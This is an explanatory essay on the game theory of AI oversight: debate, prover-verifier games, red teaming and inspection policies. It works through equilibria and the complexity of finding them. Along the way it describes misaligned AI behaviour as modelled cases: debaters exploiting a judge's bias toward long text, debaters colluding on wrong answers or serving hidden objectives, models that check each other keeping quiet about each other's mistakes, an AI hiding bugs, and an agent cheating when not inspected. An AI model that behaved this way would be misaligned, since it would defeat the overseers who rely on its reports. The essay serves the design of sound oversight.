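# When Is It Justified to Model AI Oversight as a Zero-Sum Game?

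## What it means to model oversight as a zero-sum game

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. This gets harder as the systems improve, because at some point the people checking an answer can no longer follow it. Several proposed methods deal with this by adding an opponent. For example, one AI system argues for an answer while another argues against it, or one system writes hostile requests and another tries to handle them safely. Researchers usually describe such set-ups with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Very often they use its best-understood model, the zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses.

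Researchers use "zero-sum" in at least three senses, and whether a zero-sum model suits AI oversight depends on which one they mean. Telling these senses apart requires a little game theory.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics defines a game as having players, each with a set of possible courses of action (strategies). The outcome depends on all the players' choices, and the players have preferences over the outcomes and know each other's preferences. Payoffs are numbers that express those preferences and need not be money. In machine learning, the payoff is usually the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase.

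Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows how this works. Two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a penny at the same time. Even takes Odd's penny if the faces match, and Odd takes Even's if they differ. Each cell of the table gives Even's payoff first.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

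The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, and that is all "zero-sum" means.

A player who always makes the same choice can be beaten every round. If Even always shows heads, for example, Odd can win by always showing tails. Both players do better to choose at random, which is called playing a mixed strategy. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. At q = 1/2 both are zero, so Even has no reason to prefer either face, and the same reasoning applies to Odd. When both players show heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in matching pennies.

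The fair toss also gives Even an average of zero whatever Odd does. The best expected payoff a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does, is the player's security level. Even can guarantee zero, and Odd can hold Even to zero. The value of the game is the number that is both the most Even can guarantee and the least Odd can hold Even to, which here is zero. The minimax theorem establishes that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value. If one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds as best it can, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In matching pennies, a player who commits to heads then loses every round, while one who commits to a fair toss still averages zero.

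If each player in a zero-sum game receives a penny before every round, the payoffs in each cell add up to two instead of zero, but neither player has any reason to play differently. Textbooks such as Runestone Academy's *Introduction to Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* therefore treat games with a constant total and games with a zero total as the same thing.

Now suppose that a bystander pays each player three pennies whenever both coins show tails.

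| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +4, +2 |

This is a general-sum game, in which the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, so the players can gain or lose together. Odd now does better by showing tails, whatever Even does. Even can work this out and shows tails too. Odd loses the match every round but still gains two pennies, while Even gains four. All six pennies come from the bystander, who has no strategy and does not appear in the payoff table.

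If Even ignored Odd's motives and planned for the worst, Even would show heads five times in seven, which guarantees an average of 3/7 of a penny whichever face Odd shows. This is Even's security level in the new game, and it is far below four.

### Who plays whom

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two AI systems answer a question and argue in front of a judge. The judge picks a winner, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning. The sum in "zero-sum" is the sum of the two debaters' payoffs. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for instance, the first debater's expected payoff is the probability P of a verdict in its favour and the second's is 1 − P, so the total is always one.

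The two players in a prover-verifier game are a capable but untrusted prover, which argues for an answer, and a weaker, trusted verifier, which decides whether to accept it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rewards the verifier for being correct and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. Their payoffs conflict when the true answer is no, but both players want a "yes" when the true answer is yes, so this game is not zero-sum in every case.

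In red teaming, an attacker looks for inputs that cause misbehaviour, and a defender has to respond well to them anyway. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a contest over one score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower.

The two players in a debate are the debaters, not the judge. The judge is the overseer, meaning the person or trusted system whose interests the oversight serves, or a stand-in for the overseer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines the second debater's payoff as the negative of the first's, and suggests treating the judge as the part of the rules that determines which arguments are legal, when the debate stops and who gets the reward. Irving and colleagues did much the same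 in an experiment with images of digits, where they held the judge fixed and computed the debaters' best play against it.

The UBC lecture slides *From Optimality to Equilibrium* point out that interests can be exactly opposed only when there are two players, which is a mathematical reason to leave the judge out. With three players, if A's gain is always B's loss and B's gain is always C's loss, then A and C gain together.

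Because the game leaves out the judge's payoff, the debaters' payoffs can sum to zero while the judge ends up worse off, like the bystander with the pennies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a case where the judge was an AI model. In preliminary experiments, the critic, the debater that attacks the other's answer, quickly dominated by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards long text. The researchers think that training with debate leads the debaters to exploit the judge by default, unless designers restrict them. Opposed rewards don't prevent this on their own, because rewarding a debater for winning also rewards length if length helps it win.

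### Three claims in one word

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) describes the debate setting as "predominantly captured by zero-sum games". A reader could interpret this in three ways, each of which would need a different defence.

Calling oversight a zero-sum game could be a description of the reward rule. Whoever designs the training sets each model's reward, and can make one model's reward the negative of the other's. Kovařík and Carey list the debaters' incentives among the "design elements" of a debate, alongside the legal answers and the stopping condition. One reason to choose opposed rewards is that if both debaters were rewarded whenever both answers looked good, each would have a reason to keep quiet about the other's mistakes.

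Checking whether a reward rule is zero-sum mostly means reading the code and going through every possible outcome, including draws and aborted games. Real systems often fail this check in small ways. Liu and colleagues start from an exactly zero-sum game, but in training they also reward each player for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Both players can collect that reward in the same round, so their rewards no longer sum to a constant. The rewards in OpenAI's red-teaming system are further from zero-sum. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "typically asymmetric". The attacker is rewarded for a valid failure by the defender, and the defender is rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing its original task. If the defender resists the attack but fails the task, both can get nothing.

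"Zero-sum" could also express a worst-case assumption, with the overseer on one side and the AI on the other. The overseer plans as if the AI's payoff were the negative of its own, without having to believe that it is, and picks the plan with the best guaranteed result. Soundness, the standard requirement for a verifier, takes this form because the verifier must reject false claims whatever the prover does. This covers a prover that is trying to deceive the verifier, without any estimate of how likely such a prover is.

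The reason to plan this way is that we don't know the AI's goals and could lose a lot, but this has to be weighed against what we give up by being cautious. Even, for example, gets 3/7 of a penny when four pennies were available.

A designer can adopt opposed rewards without making this assumption. Irving and colleagues emphasise that their debate has no adversary whose reward comes from fooling the human, and that both debaters can argue for the same answer. The rule sets the debaters against each other but not against the judge.

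The remaining reading is a description of what the systems in fact pursue. This is an empirical claim about trained models, and the reward code cannot settle it, because a model may come out of training with aims that the reward never mentioned. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, gives a model of debaters with such aims. Each debater's payoff is

U = I + ε · U_human

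where I is 1 if the human selects that debater and 0 otherwise, U_human is 1 if the human ends up with the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ε measures how much the debater cares about that. A negative ε means that the debater prefers the human to be wrong.

With two debaters, the I terms always add up to one because the human selects exactly one debater. The ε terms do not cancel, so the total is 1 when the human is wrong and 1 + 2ε when the human is right. If ε is negative for both debaters, they share an interest in a wrong answer, even if the designer's rule puts them in strict competition.

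### What happens when the description is false

Suppose experiments show that two debaters care about something besides winning. The description of their preferences as zero-sum is then false, but the reward rule still applies because it concerns how the designer rewards them. Any prediction that assumed the debaters care only about winning is now in doubt, and how badly it fails depends on the details.

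In Sornwanee's model, two debaters who both slightly prefer the human to be wrong can still end up telling the truth. This happens when the question has two possible answers, the debate is long enough, and the truth is slightly easier to support than the falsehood. The debaters announce their answers one after the other. If the first announces the falsehood, the second does best to tell the truth and win, because it values winning more than a human error. The first debater foresees this, so in equilibrium both give the correct answer. With a third debater, all three give the wrong answer, because the side with more debaters now wins and each debater would rather be in a majority that misleads the human.

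A second aim can also do harm even when every verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that maximises its chance of winning plus a weighted hidden objective, such as passing the judge information about a matter outside the debate. Many arguments may be equally likely to win, so the debater can choose whichever serves the hidden objective, with little or no reduction in its chance of winning.

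The worst-case assumption is harder to refute with evidence of this kind. A guarantee that holds against every strategy also holds against whatever strategy a friendly or indifferent AI uses, and finding that today's models are harmless does not show that the next one will be. Good arguments against the assumption show that it requires giving up too much, that the overseer overlooked something the AI could do, or that the overseer miscounted the opponents. For example, a plan that relies on debater B to expose debater A is not really a worst-case plan if it assumes the worst about A but trusts B.

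### Why funders are asking

Governments have started to fund research on questions like these. *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) is a request for research from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It belongs to The Alignment Project, a fund that had over £15 million when the request came out. By March 2026 the fund had awarded £27 million to 60 projects (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*).

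The request invites work on how different forms of misaligned incentives affect outcomes and how well safety proposals hold up under other equilibrium concepts or modelling assumptions. It covers the assumptions under which debate protocols fail if the AI systems have their own objectives, ways to safely use a model already known to be misaligned, and ways to stop AI agents from colluding with the system that monitors them.

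The honesty of Sornwanee's two debaters depends on the choice of equilibrium concept. The result uses subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player makes its best choice at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The Alignment Project warns that this concept may be too narrow for AI systems that can credibly commit to a course of action. Suppose the two debaters could bind themselves in advance to give the same wrong answer. Each would still have an even chance of being selected, as when both tell the truth. Both would gain, because they prefer the human to be wrong.

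## What opposed payoffs guarantee and what is lost without them

Sornwanee's two debaters can benefit from committing to the same wrong answer only because they share an interest in it. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players have no shared interest, and a player neither gains nor loses by announcing a well-chosen strategy in advance. This and several other guarantees follow from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, but most of them fail when the payoffs are not opposed.

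### The minimax theorem

Suppose the first player has m actions and the second has n. An m × n matrix A lists what the first player receives for each pair of actions, and the second player receives the negative. If the first player mixes its actions with probabilities x and the second with probabilities y, the first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the average of the entries of A weighted by how often each pair comes up. Von Neumann proved that for every such matrix

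max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v.

On the left, the first player chooses x knowing that the second will see it and reply as damagingly as possible. The resulting payoff is the first player's security level. On the right, the second player chooses first. Moving second can't hurt, so the left side is never larger than the right. The theorem establishes that the two sides are equal, which depends on the players being able to randomise. In matching pennies without randomisation, the left side is −1 and the right side is +1.

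In a slightly less symmetrical game, an AI model has hidden one bug in a program, either in the server code or in the client code, and a reviewer has time to read only one of them. The table gives the probability that she finds the bug, which is her payoff. The model's payoff is the probability that she misses it, so the two payoffs always add up to one.

| | Bug in server code | Bug in client code |
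|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads server code | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reviewer reads client code | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If she reads the server code with probability p, she finds a server bug with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p and a client bug with probability 0.6(1 − p). The first probability rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 0.4. If the model puts the bug in the server code with probability q, reading the server code finds it with probability 0.8q and reading the client code finds it with probability 0.6 − 0.4q. These are equal at q = 1/2, where both are again 0.4, which is the value of the game.

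The reviewer should read the client code two-thirds of the time, even though she is better at spotting bugs in the server code. Reading the client code sometimes turns up a server bug, but reading the server code never turns up a client bug. She is also guaranteed her 0.4 whatever the model's actual objective is.

### Why it doesn't matter which equilibrium the players reach

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they all give the same payoffs. In an equilibrium (x, y), y is a best reply to x, so the first player's payoff is the least x can yield, which is at most the game's value v. Since x is also a best reply to y, the payoff is the most the first player can get against y, which is at least v. The payoff is therefore exactly v, so x guarantees the first player at least v and y holds the first player to at most v.

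If (x′, y′) is a second equilibrium, then (x, y′) is also an equilibrium, because x guarantees v and y′ concedes no more than v. Each player can therefore choose its strategy from either equilibrium without knowing which one the other player chose from.

General-sum games lack the guarantees that opposed payoffs provide. Suppose two AI agents exchange files, and each has to choose between an old format and a new one. The new format is better, but neither agent benefits if their choices don't match.

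| | New format | Old format |
|---|---|---|
| New format | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Old format | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents choosing the new format is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the old one. In a third equilibrium, each picks the new format with probability 1/3 and gets 2/3 on average. If one agent follows the first equilibrium and chooses the new format while the other follows the second and chooses the old one, both get nothing. To predict what happens, we need a theory of which equilibrium the agents settle on. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

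A proof that honesty is *an* equilibrium of a general-sum oversight game is a fairly weak guarantee, because there may be a dishonest equilibrium that the players prefer. Opposed payoffs remove part of this problem, since each debater in a zero-sum debate gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. But the judge's payoff isn't in the matrix, so the judge could still learn the truth in one equilibrium and be misled in another.

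### Finding an equilibrium

To solve a zero-sum game, the first player can look for the largest number v such that

x₁a₁ⱼ + x₂a₂ⱼ + … + xₘaₘⱼ ≥ v for every action j of the second player,

where the probabilities x₁, …, xₘ are non-negative and add up to one. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The second player's problem is the same program's dual, its mirror image, so the two have the same answer.

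The reason this works becomes clearer if we write B for the second player's payoffs and allow it to be anything. A pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

(best payoff against y) + (best payoff against x) − xᵀ(A + B)y = 0.

The left side is the total that the two players could gain by deviating separately, so it is never negative. The last term multiplies the unknown x by the unknown y, so linear programming cannot solve the problem. When B = −A, that term is zero.

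When payoffs aren't opposed, finding an equilibrium appears to be much harder. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one. A network of one-way arrows illustrates the difficulty. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so if we know a point where one path starts, the network must contain another endpoint. But the network can be exponentially large, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding another endpoint. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to this one.

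Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium in games with three or more players is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved the same for two players. Their results also cover approximate equilibria, called ε-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. According to *Pure-Circuit* (2022), Daskalakis and colleagues showed hardness when ε is exponentially small, and Chen and colleagues extended this to ε that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game.

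Rougher approximations of an equilibrium are easier to compute. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best polynomial-time method for two players now guarantees an ε of about 0.31 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This means a player may still be able to gain nearly a third of the payoff range by deviating.

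### Do the complexity results of 2026 change this?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped refute several assumptions that complexity theorists had long used to argue that problems are hard. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists three that were refuted within weeks. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. OpenAI and then Anthropic found faster algorithms. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the main factor in the running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

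The PPAD-completeness results never relied on ETH, so the contrast between a linear program and a PPAD-complete problem still holds. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (November 2026) still builds on the hardness of computing two-player equilibria.

Some finer results do rely on assumptions of this type. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that for some fixed ε, finding an ε-equilibrium of an n × n game takes roughly n^(log n) time. With 1,000 actions a side, that is about 10³⁰ steps, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants. The proof assumes a version of ETH for PPAD, under which the path-following problem takes close to exponential time. Deng and colleagues point out that the refutations of ETH don't directly contradict this version, because its original wording already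 allows savings as small as those OpenAI and Anthropic found.

*Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^{o(log n)}-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) addresses the selection problem of finding an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff, such as the one where both agents use the new file format. It shows that a polynomial-time method would solve SAT in time of about 2^√n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This would have contradicted ETH, which has since been refuted, but 2^√n is still far faster than the new algorithms. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on a weaker assumption from 1990, which rules out time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0 and which the new algorithms don't violate. Because this assumption also rules out 2^√n, it still implies that the selection problem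 has no polynomial-time method.

Other results from 2026 strengthen the case for hardness. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) rests on two conjectures, ETH for PPAD and a "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which is roughly that the hardness persists when a fixed fraction of the players may be far from their best replies. OpenAI has since proved the second conjecture in "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", part of the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Assuming ETH for PPAD, Deng and colleagues prove that for any ε below 1, some fixed number of players makes ε-equilibria impossible to find in polynomial time.

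OpenAI's collection also includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games, which are zero-sum games where two opponents move a token around a graph. Quasipolynomial time is only a little slower than polynomial time. No result in the collection shows that Nash equilibria of general games can be computed in polynomial time.

None of this proves that equilibria of general-sum games are hard to find. A proposed two-player equilibrium is quick to check, so finding one would also be quick if P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. A proof of hardness would therefore settle P versus NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes that question as still open and doesn't expect any human or machine to settle it in his lifetime. After the autumn of 2026 it would be unwise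 to treat any unproved hardness assumption as certain, but there is no sign yet of the gap closing.

### Committing first

If the reviewer publishes that she reads the server code one time in three, she still finds the bug with probability 0.4, provided that the model doesn't see what she chose this time. Committing first to the best mixed strategy gives exactly the value of the game, so the Stackelberg and Nash outcomes have the same payoffs. An overseer can therefore disclose an inspection policy without weakening it. Committing to a single action would still be a mistake, as it was in matching pennies.

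In a general-sum game, the order of moves can change the outcome. If one of the agents exchanging files announces that it will use the new format, the other follows and both get 2. Here commitment solves the selection problem for both agents, but in other games it helps one player at the other's expense. Suppose two agents want the same machine and both lose their work if both try to use it. If one visibly commits to using it, the other has to give way.

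This means a model of a general-sum oversight game has to include who can make binding commitments. In two-player general-sum games, the leader's best mixed commitment is tractable to compute, even though finding a Nash equilibrium of these games is PPAD-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that it can be found by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions.

### Learning by playing

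In training, language models play against each other and adjust; nobody writes down a payoff matrix and solves a linear program. A theorem also covers this process for zero-sum games, and its proof is short.

A player's average regret is how much more it would have earned per round by playing the best fixed strategy against what the opponent actually did. Suppose the players use strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T over T rounds, and each has average regret of at most e. Let u be the first player's average payoff, and let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies.

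Playing a fixed x against each of y₁, …, y_T earns the same on average as playing it against ȳ. The first player's low regret therefore means that no x earns more than u + e against ȳ. The second player loses u on average, so its low regret means that x̄ earns the first player at least u − e against any y. When x̄ is played against ȳ, the first player gets at least u − e and could get at most u + e by switching, a gain of at most 2e. By the same argument, the second player can gain at most 2e by switching. The average strategies therefore form a 2e-equilibrium, and u is within e of the value of the game.

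The argument needs opposed payoffs so that both bounds refer to the same number u. In a general-sum game the two players have separate averages, and the argument fails. Suppose that the agents exchanging files both use the new format on odd days and the old one on even days. Each averages 1.5. Against the same behaviour by the other agent, always using the new format would have earned 1 and always using the old one 0.5, so neither has any regret. But each agent's average strategy is to use each format half the time. If both followed that strategy independently, they would average only 0.75 each, and either could get 1 by always using the new format. Their low-regret play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that neither would do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. This condition is much looser than Nash equilibrium, and the pattern depends on the agents' choices being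 linked.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a cleverer learning rule could reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. The paper considers rules that always reach an equilibrium and whose progress can be measured by some steadily changing quantity. It proves that the steps of such a rule and its measure of progress can't both be easy to compute unless PPAD equals CLS, a class within PPAD that captures what gradient descent on a single smooth function can find.

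Multiplicative weights is a standard learning rule with low regret. The player gives each action a weight and raises the weights of actions that would have done well. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret is at most √(ln n / 2T) after T rounds. For a million actions, about 69,000 rounds bring this bound down to 0.01. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) applies the same method to a setting close to AI debate, in which one team of provers tries to make a verifier accept a claim and the other tries to make it reject the claim. The paper treats this as a zero-sum game and finds near-optimal strategies for both teams.

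In a game played in language, each possible reply is an action, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies of 100 tokens. By the formula, reaching a regret of 0.01 takes only about five million rounds, but the player would have to update 10⁴⁷⁰ weights in each round. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, by Xinyi Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem by assuming an oracle, a procedure that supplies good replies on request, much as an AI model does. Its algorithm's computation grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

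The algorithm also keeps a stricter kind of regret low, which compares each action with what the player would have earned by swapping it for another every time it came up. When all players keep this regret low, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, even in general-sum games. This is a stricter condition than coarse correlated equilibrium. Ideas from the analysis were also tried in AI debates, where a judge model decided after each round whether to hear more or to stop and state how probable each answer was. The guarantee depends on how good the oracle is, and a language model that misses the best argument does not meet the theorem's assumption.

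### Playing again and again

Most oversight involves repeated interactions between the same models. If the reviewer's game runs for a thousand programs, she can guarantee an average of 0.4 by randomizing independently with the same probabilities each time, and the model can hold her to 0.4 in the same way. Memory and threats add nothing to optimal play. The model can't offer her anything in return for leniency, since anything good for it is bad for her. Experience helps her only against an opponent that plays badly, because she can learn its habits and exploit them.

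Suppose two AI models check each other's work every day, and each can report the other's mistakes or keep quiet. If both report, each gets 1, and if both keep quiet, each gets 3. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. On a single day, each model does better by reporting, whatever the other does, and the overseer wants them to report.

But suppose that after each day the arrangement continues with probability d, and that both models follow the rule "keep quiet until the other reports, then report forever". Keeping quiet is worth 3/(1 − d) in total, and reporting today is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Keeping quiet is at least as good when d ≥ 1/3, so permanent silence is then an equilibrium.

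The folk theorem generalises this. If two players are patient enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each more than its security level. In this example, that includes 3 each, barely more than 1 each, and a range of lopsided splits. Repetition therefore makes the selection problem far worse. In a zero-sum game, one player can get more than its security level only if the other gets less, so the security levels v and −v remain the only equilibrium payoffs.

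### Which games get these benefits

The payoffs don't have to add up to zero or even to a constant. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) studied strictly competitive games, in which, whenever the players move from one pair of mixed strategies to another, one gains only if the other loses. They proved that in every such game the second player's payoffs are B = −cA + d, where A is the first player's payoffs and c > 0 and d are constants. Rescaling and shifting one player's payoffs therefore makes the game zero-sum.

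The words "mixed strategies" matter in that definition. Suppose each debater gets 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.4 for a draw. The two debaters rank the three outcomes in opposite order, so the game would count as strictly competitive if the definition covered only pure strategies. But both prefer an even chance of winning or losing, worth 0.5, to a certain draw, so they share an interest in avoiding draws. Setting the payoff for a draw at 0.5 removes that shared interest.

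The guarantees also require that the game have only two players. Any game with n players becomes a zero-sum game with n + 1 if we add a dummy player who makes no choices and receives the negative of everyone else's total payoff. The bystander who paid out six pennies is such a dummy. Calling a game with three or more players "zero-sum" therefore rules out nothing. Adding a dummy turns every two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game, so equilibria in three-player zero-sum games are just as hard to find as in two-player general-sum games.

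Cai and Daskalakis (2011) found an exception. In their games, each player plays a separate two-player zero-sum game against each neighbour but must use the same strategy in all of them. Linear programming still finds an equilibrium, and the average strategies of players with low regret still approach one. But later work with Candogan and Papadimitriou showed that a player's payoff can differ from one equilibrium to another, and that strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together.

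Putting the players into two opposed teams doesn't restore the guarantees. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that with two players on each side, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete at polynomially small ε, even when the payoffs come from pairwise interactions. Teammates have the same payoff but choose separately, so each team faces a coordination problem. A debate between two pairs of models is therefore a different kind of game from a debate between two models, unless each pair acts as a single player.

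### Neural networks

Even with two players and exactly opposed rewards, training can go wrong. The theorem about regret concerns average strategies, and the current ones may never settle. In matching pennies, let a be the probability that Even shows heads minus the probability that Even shows tails, and let b be the same for Odd. Even's expected payoff is ab. If both players adjust by gradient steps of size s, a becomes a + sb and b becomes b − sa. The squared distance from equilibrium then changes from a² + b² to

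(a + sb)² + (b − sa)² = (1 + s²)(a² + b²).

The players move further from the equilibrium at a = b = 0 with every step. With s = 0.1 the distance doubles about every 140 steps, and the players circle outwards until a probability reaches 0 or 1. In a small game the trainer can fix this by using the averages, but averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't average their behaviour. The trainer would have to keep old versions and choose among them at random, or use a learning rule designed to damp the cycling.

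Irving and colleagues hope that some version of gradient descent, such as self-play, can find approximate equilibria in debate and that training is stable around them. They suggest that if training is unstable, agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to dishonest opponents.

A deeper problem is that the minimax theorem relies on xᵀAy being linear in each player's choice, and a network's payoff isn't linear in its parameters. Suppose one player picks a number s between 0 and 1 to minimise (s − t)², and the other picks t between 0 and 1 to maximise it. If the minimiser goes first, the best choice is 1/2 and the result is 1/4. If the maximiser goes first, the minimiser copies the number and the result is 0. The game is zero-sum, but without randomisation it has no single value, so the order of moves matters again.

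Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021) showed that for general smooth payoffs, even an approximate local solution, where neither player can gain much by a small change, is PPAD-hard to find. By contrast, gradient descent on a single smooth loss takes only polynomial time to reach a point where small changes no longer help much. The 2021 proof used constraints that tied the two players' choices together, which left open whether separate constraints would make the problem easier. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved that approximate stationary points are still PPAD-hard to find when each variable ranges over its own fixed interval. The result holds even when the payoff is a quadratic polynomial in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

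These are worst-case results, and self-play has still produced superhuman Go programs. But a developer who has trained two models on opposed rewards can't assume they are near an equilibrium. One way to check is to freeze one model, train a new opponent against it, and measure how much the opponent gains. A large gain shows that the frozen model is exploitable, but a small gain is weaker evidence that it isn't, because the new opponent may have missed the best reply.

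## Treating an AI with unknown goals as a pure adversary

Someone deciding how closely to watch a finished AI system usually doesn't know its goals, whereas a developer who trains two models on opposed rewards at least knows the rewards. One common response is to assume the system is a pure adversary. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), for example, models oversight as a two-player zero-sum game between "Houdini", which tries to break out, and a typically less capable "Guard", which tries to stop it.

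The plan doesn't assume that anyone has built an AI that wants exactly the opposite of what its overseer wants, which would be unlikely to happen by accident.

### Why the guarantee doesn't depend on the AI's goals

Suppose an AI agent does one task at a time and can either do it honestly or cheat. The overseer either inspects the work or trusts it, and the agent can't tell which she has chosen. The table gives only her payoffs.

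| | Agent is honest | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects | −1 | +1 |
| Overseer trusts | 0 | −10 |

If she inspects with probability p, she gets −p on average from an honest agent and p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 from one that cheats. Raising p lowers the first payoff and raises the second, so her worst-case average is highest when the two are equal, at p = 5/6, where both are −5/6, or about −0.83. Always inspecting would guarantee her only −1, and never inspecting would guarantee only −10.

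The agent's wishes don't appear anywhere in this calculation. An agent that cheats some of the time gives the overseer a weighted average of two numbers, both of which are −5/6. It makes no difference whether it cheats out of malice or because of a bug. If x* is her plan, y is whatever the agent does and u is her payoff, then

u(x*, y) ≥ min over all y′ of u(x*, y′) = −5/6 for every y,

which is true simply because nothing is smaller than the minimum.

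The zero-sum model also predicts how the agent will behave, and this prediction can easily be wrong. A pure adversary would cheat one time in twelve, the rate at which inspecting and trusting both earn the overseer −5/6. It would work honestly the rest of the time, because it gains whatever she loses on a wasted inspection. A real agent has no particular reason to behave like this, but the overseer's guarantee doesn't depend on the prediction.

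### What caution costs

Suppose the agent gets 0 for honest work, +1 for cheating undetected and −3 if the overseer catches it. The agent's expected payoff from cheating is (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p, which is negative when p is above 1/4. If the overseer commits to inspecting slightly more than a quarter of the time and the agent believes her, it stays honest. Her expected loss is then about 1/4 per task instead of 5/6.

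This saving depends heavily on the agent's payoff of −3 when it is caught. If that payoff is −c instead, she has to inspect with probability above 1/(1 + c) to keep the agent honest. With a small penalty of c = 0.1, she has to inspect more than 10/11 of the time. If she inspects only a quarter of the time, this agent cheats on every task, and her expected payoff is 1/4 − 10 × 3/4 = −7.25.

| Type of agent | Overseer inspects just over 1/4 of the time | Overseer inspects 5/6 of the time |
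|---|---|---|
| Minds getting caught (−3) | Honest; she gets about −0.25 | Honest; −0.83 |
| Barely minds (−0.1) | Cheats; about −7.25 | Cheats; −0.83 |
| Pure adversary | Cheats; about −7.25 | Indifferent; −0.83 |

Caution therefore lowers the overseer's payoff by about 0.58 per task if the agent is easy to deter. Whether it is still justified depends on how likely the other cases are. Let r be the probability that the agent barely minds getting caught, and suppose that otherwise its payoff from getting caught is −3. The less cautious plan then yields −(1 − r)/4 − 7.25r = −1/4 − 7r on average, which is worse than the cautious plan's −5/6 when r is above 1/12. So an overseer who sees at least a 10% chance that the agent barely minds getting caught does better on average by treating it as a pure adversary.

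This number depends on the damage she could suffer. If she would lose 2 instead of 10 from an undetected cheat, then under the zero-sum plan she would inspect half the time and guarantee herself −1/2, and the break-even probability would rise to 25%. Planning for a pure adversary makes most sense when the worst outcome is far worse than the loss from checking.

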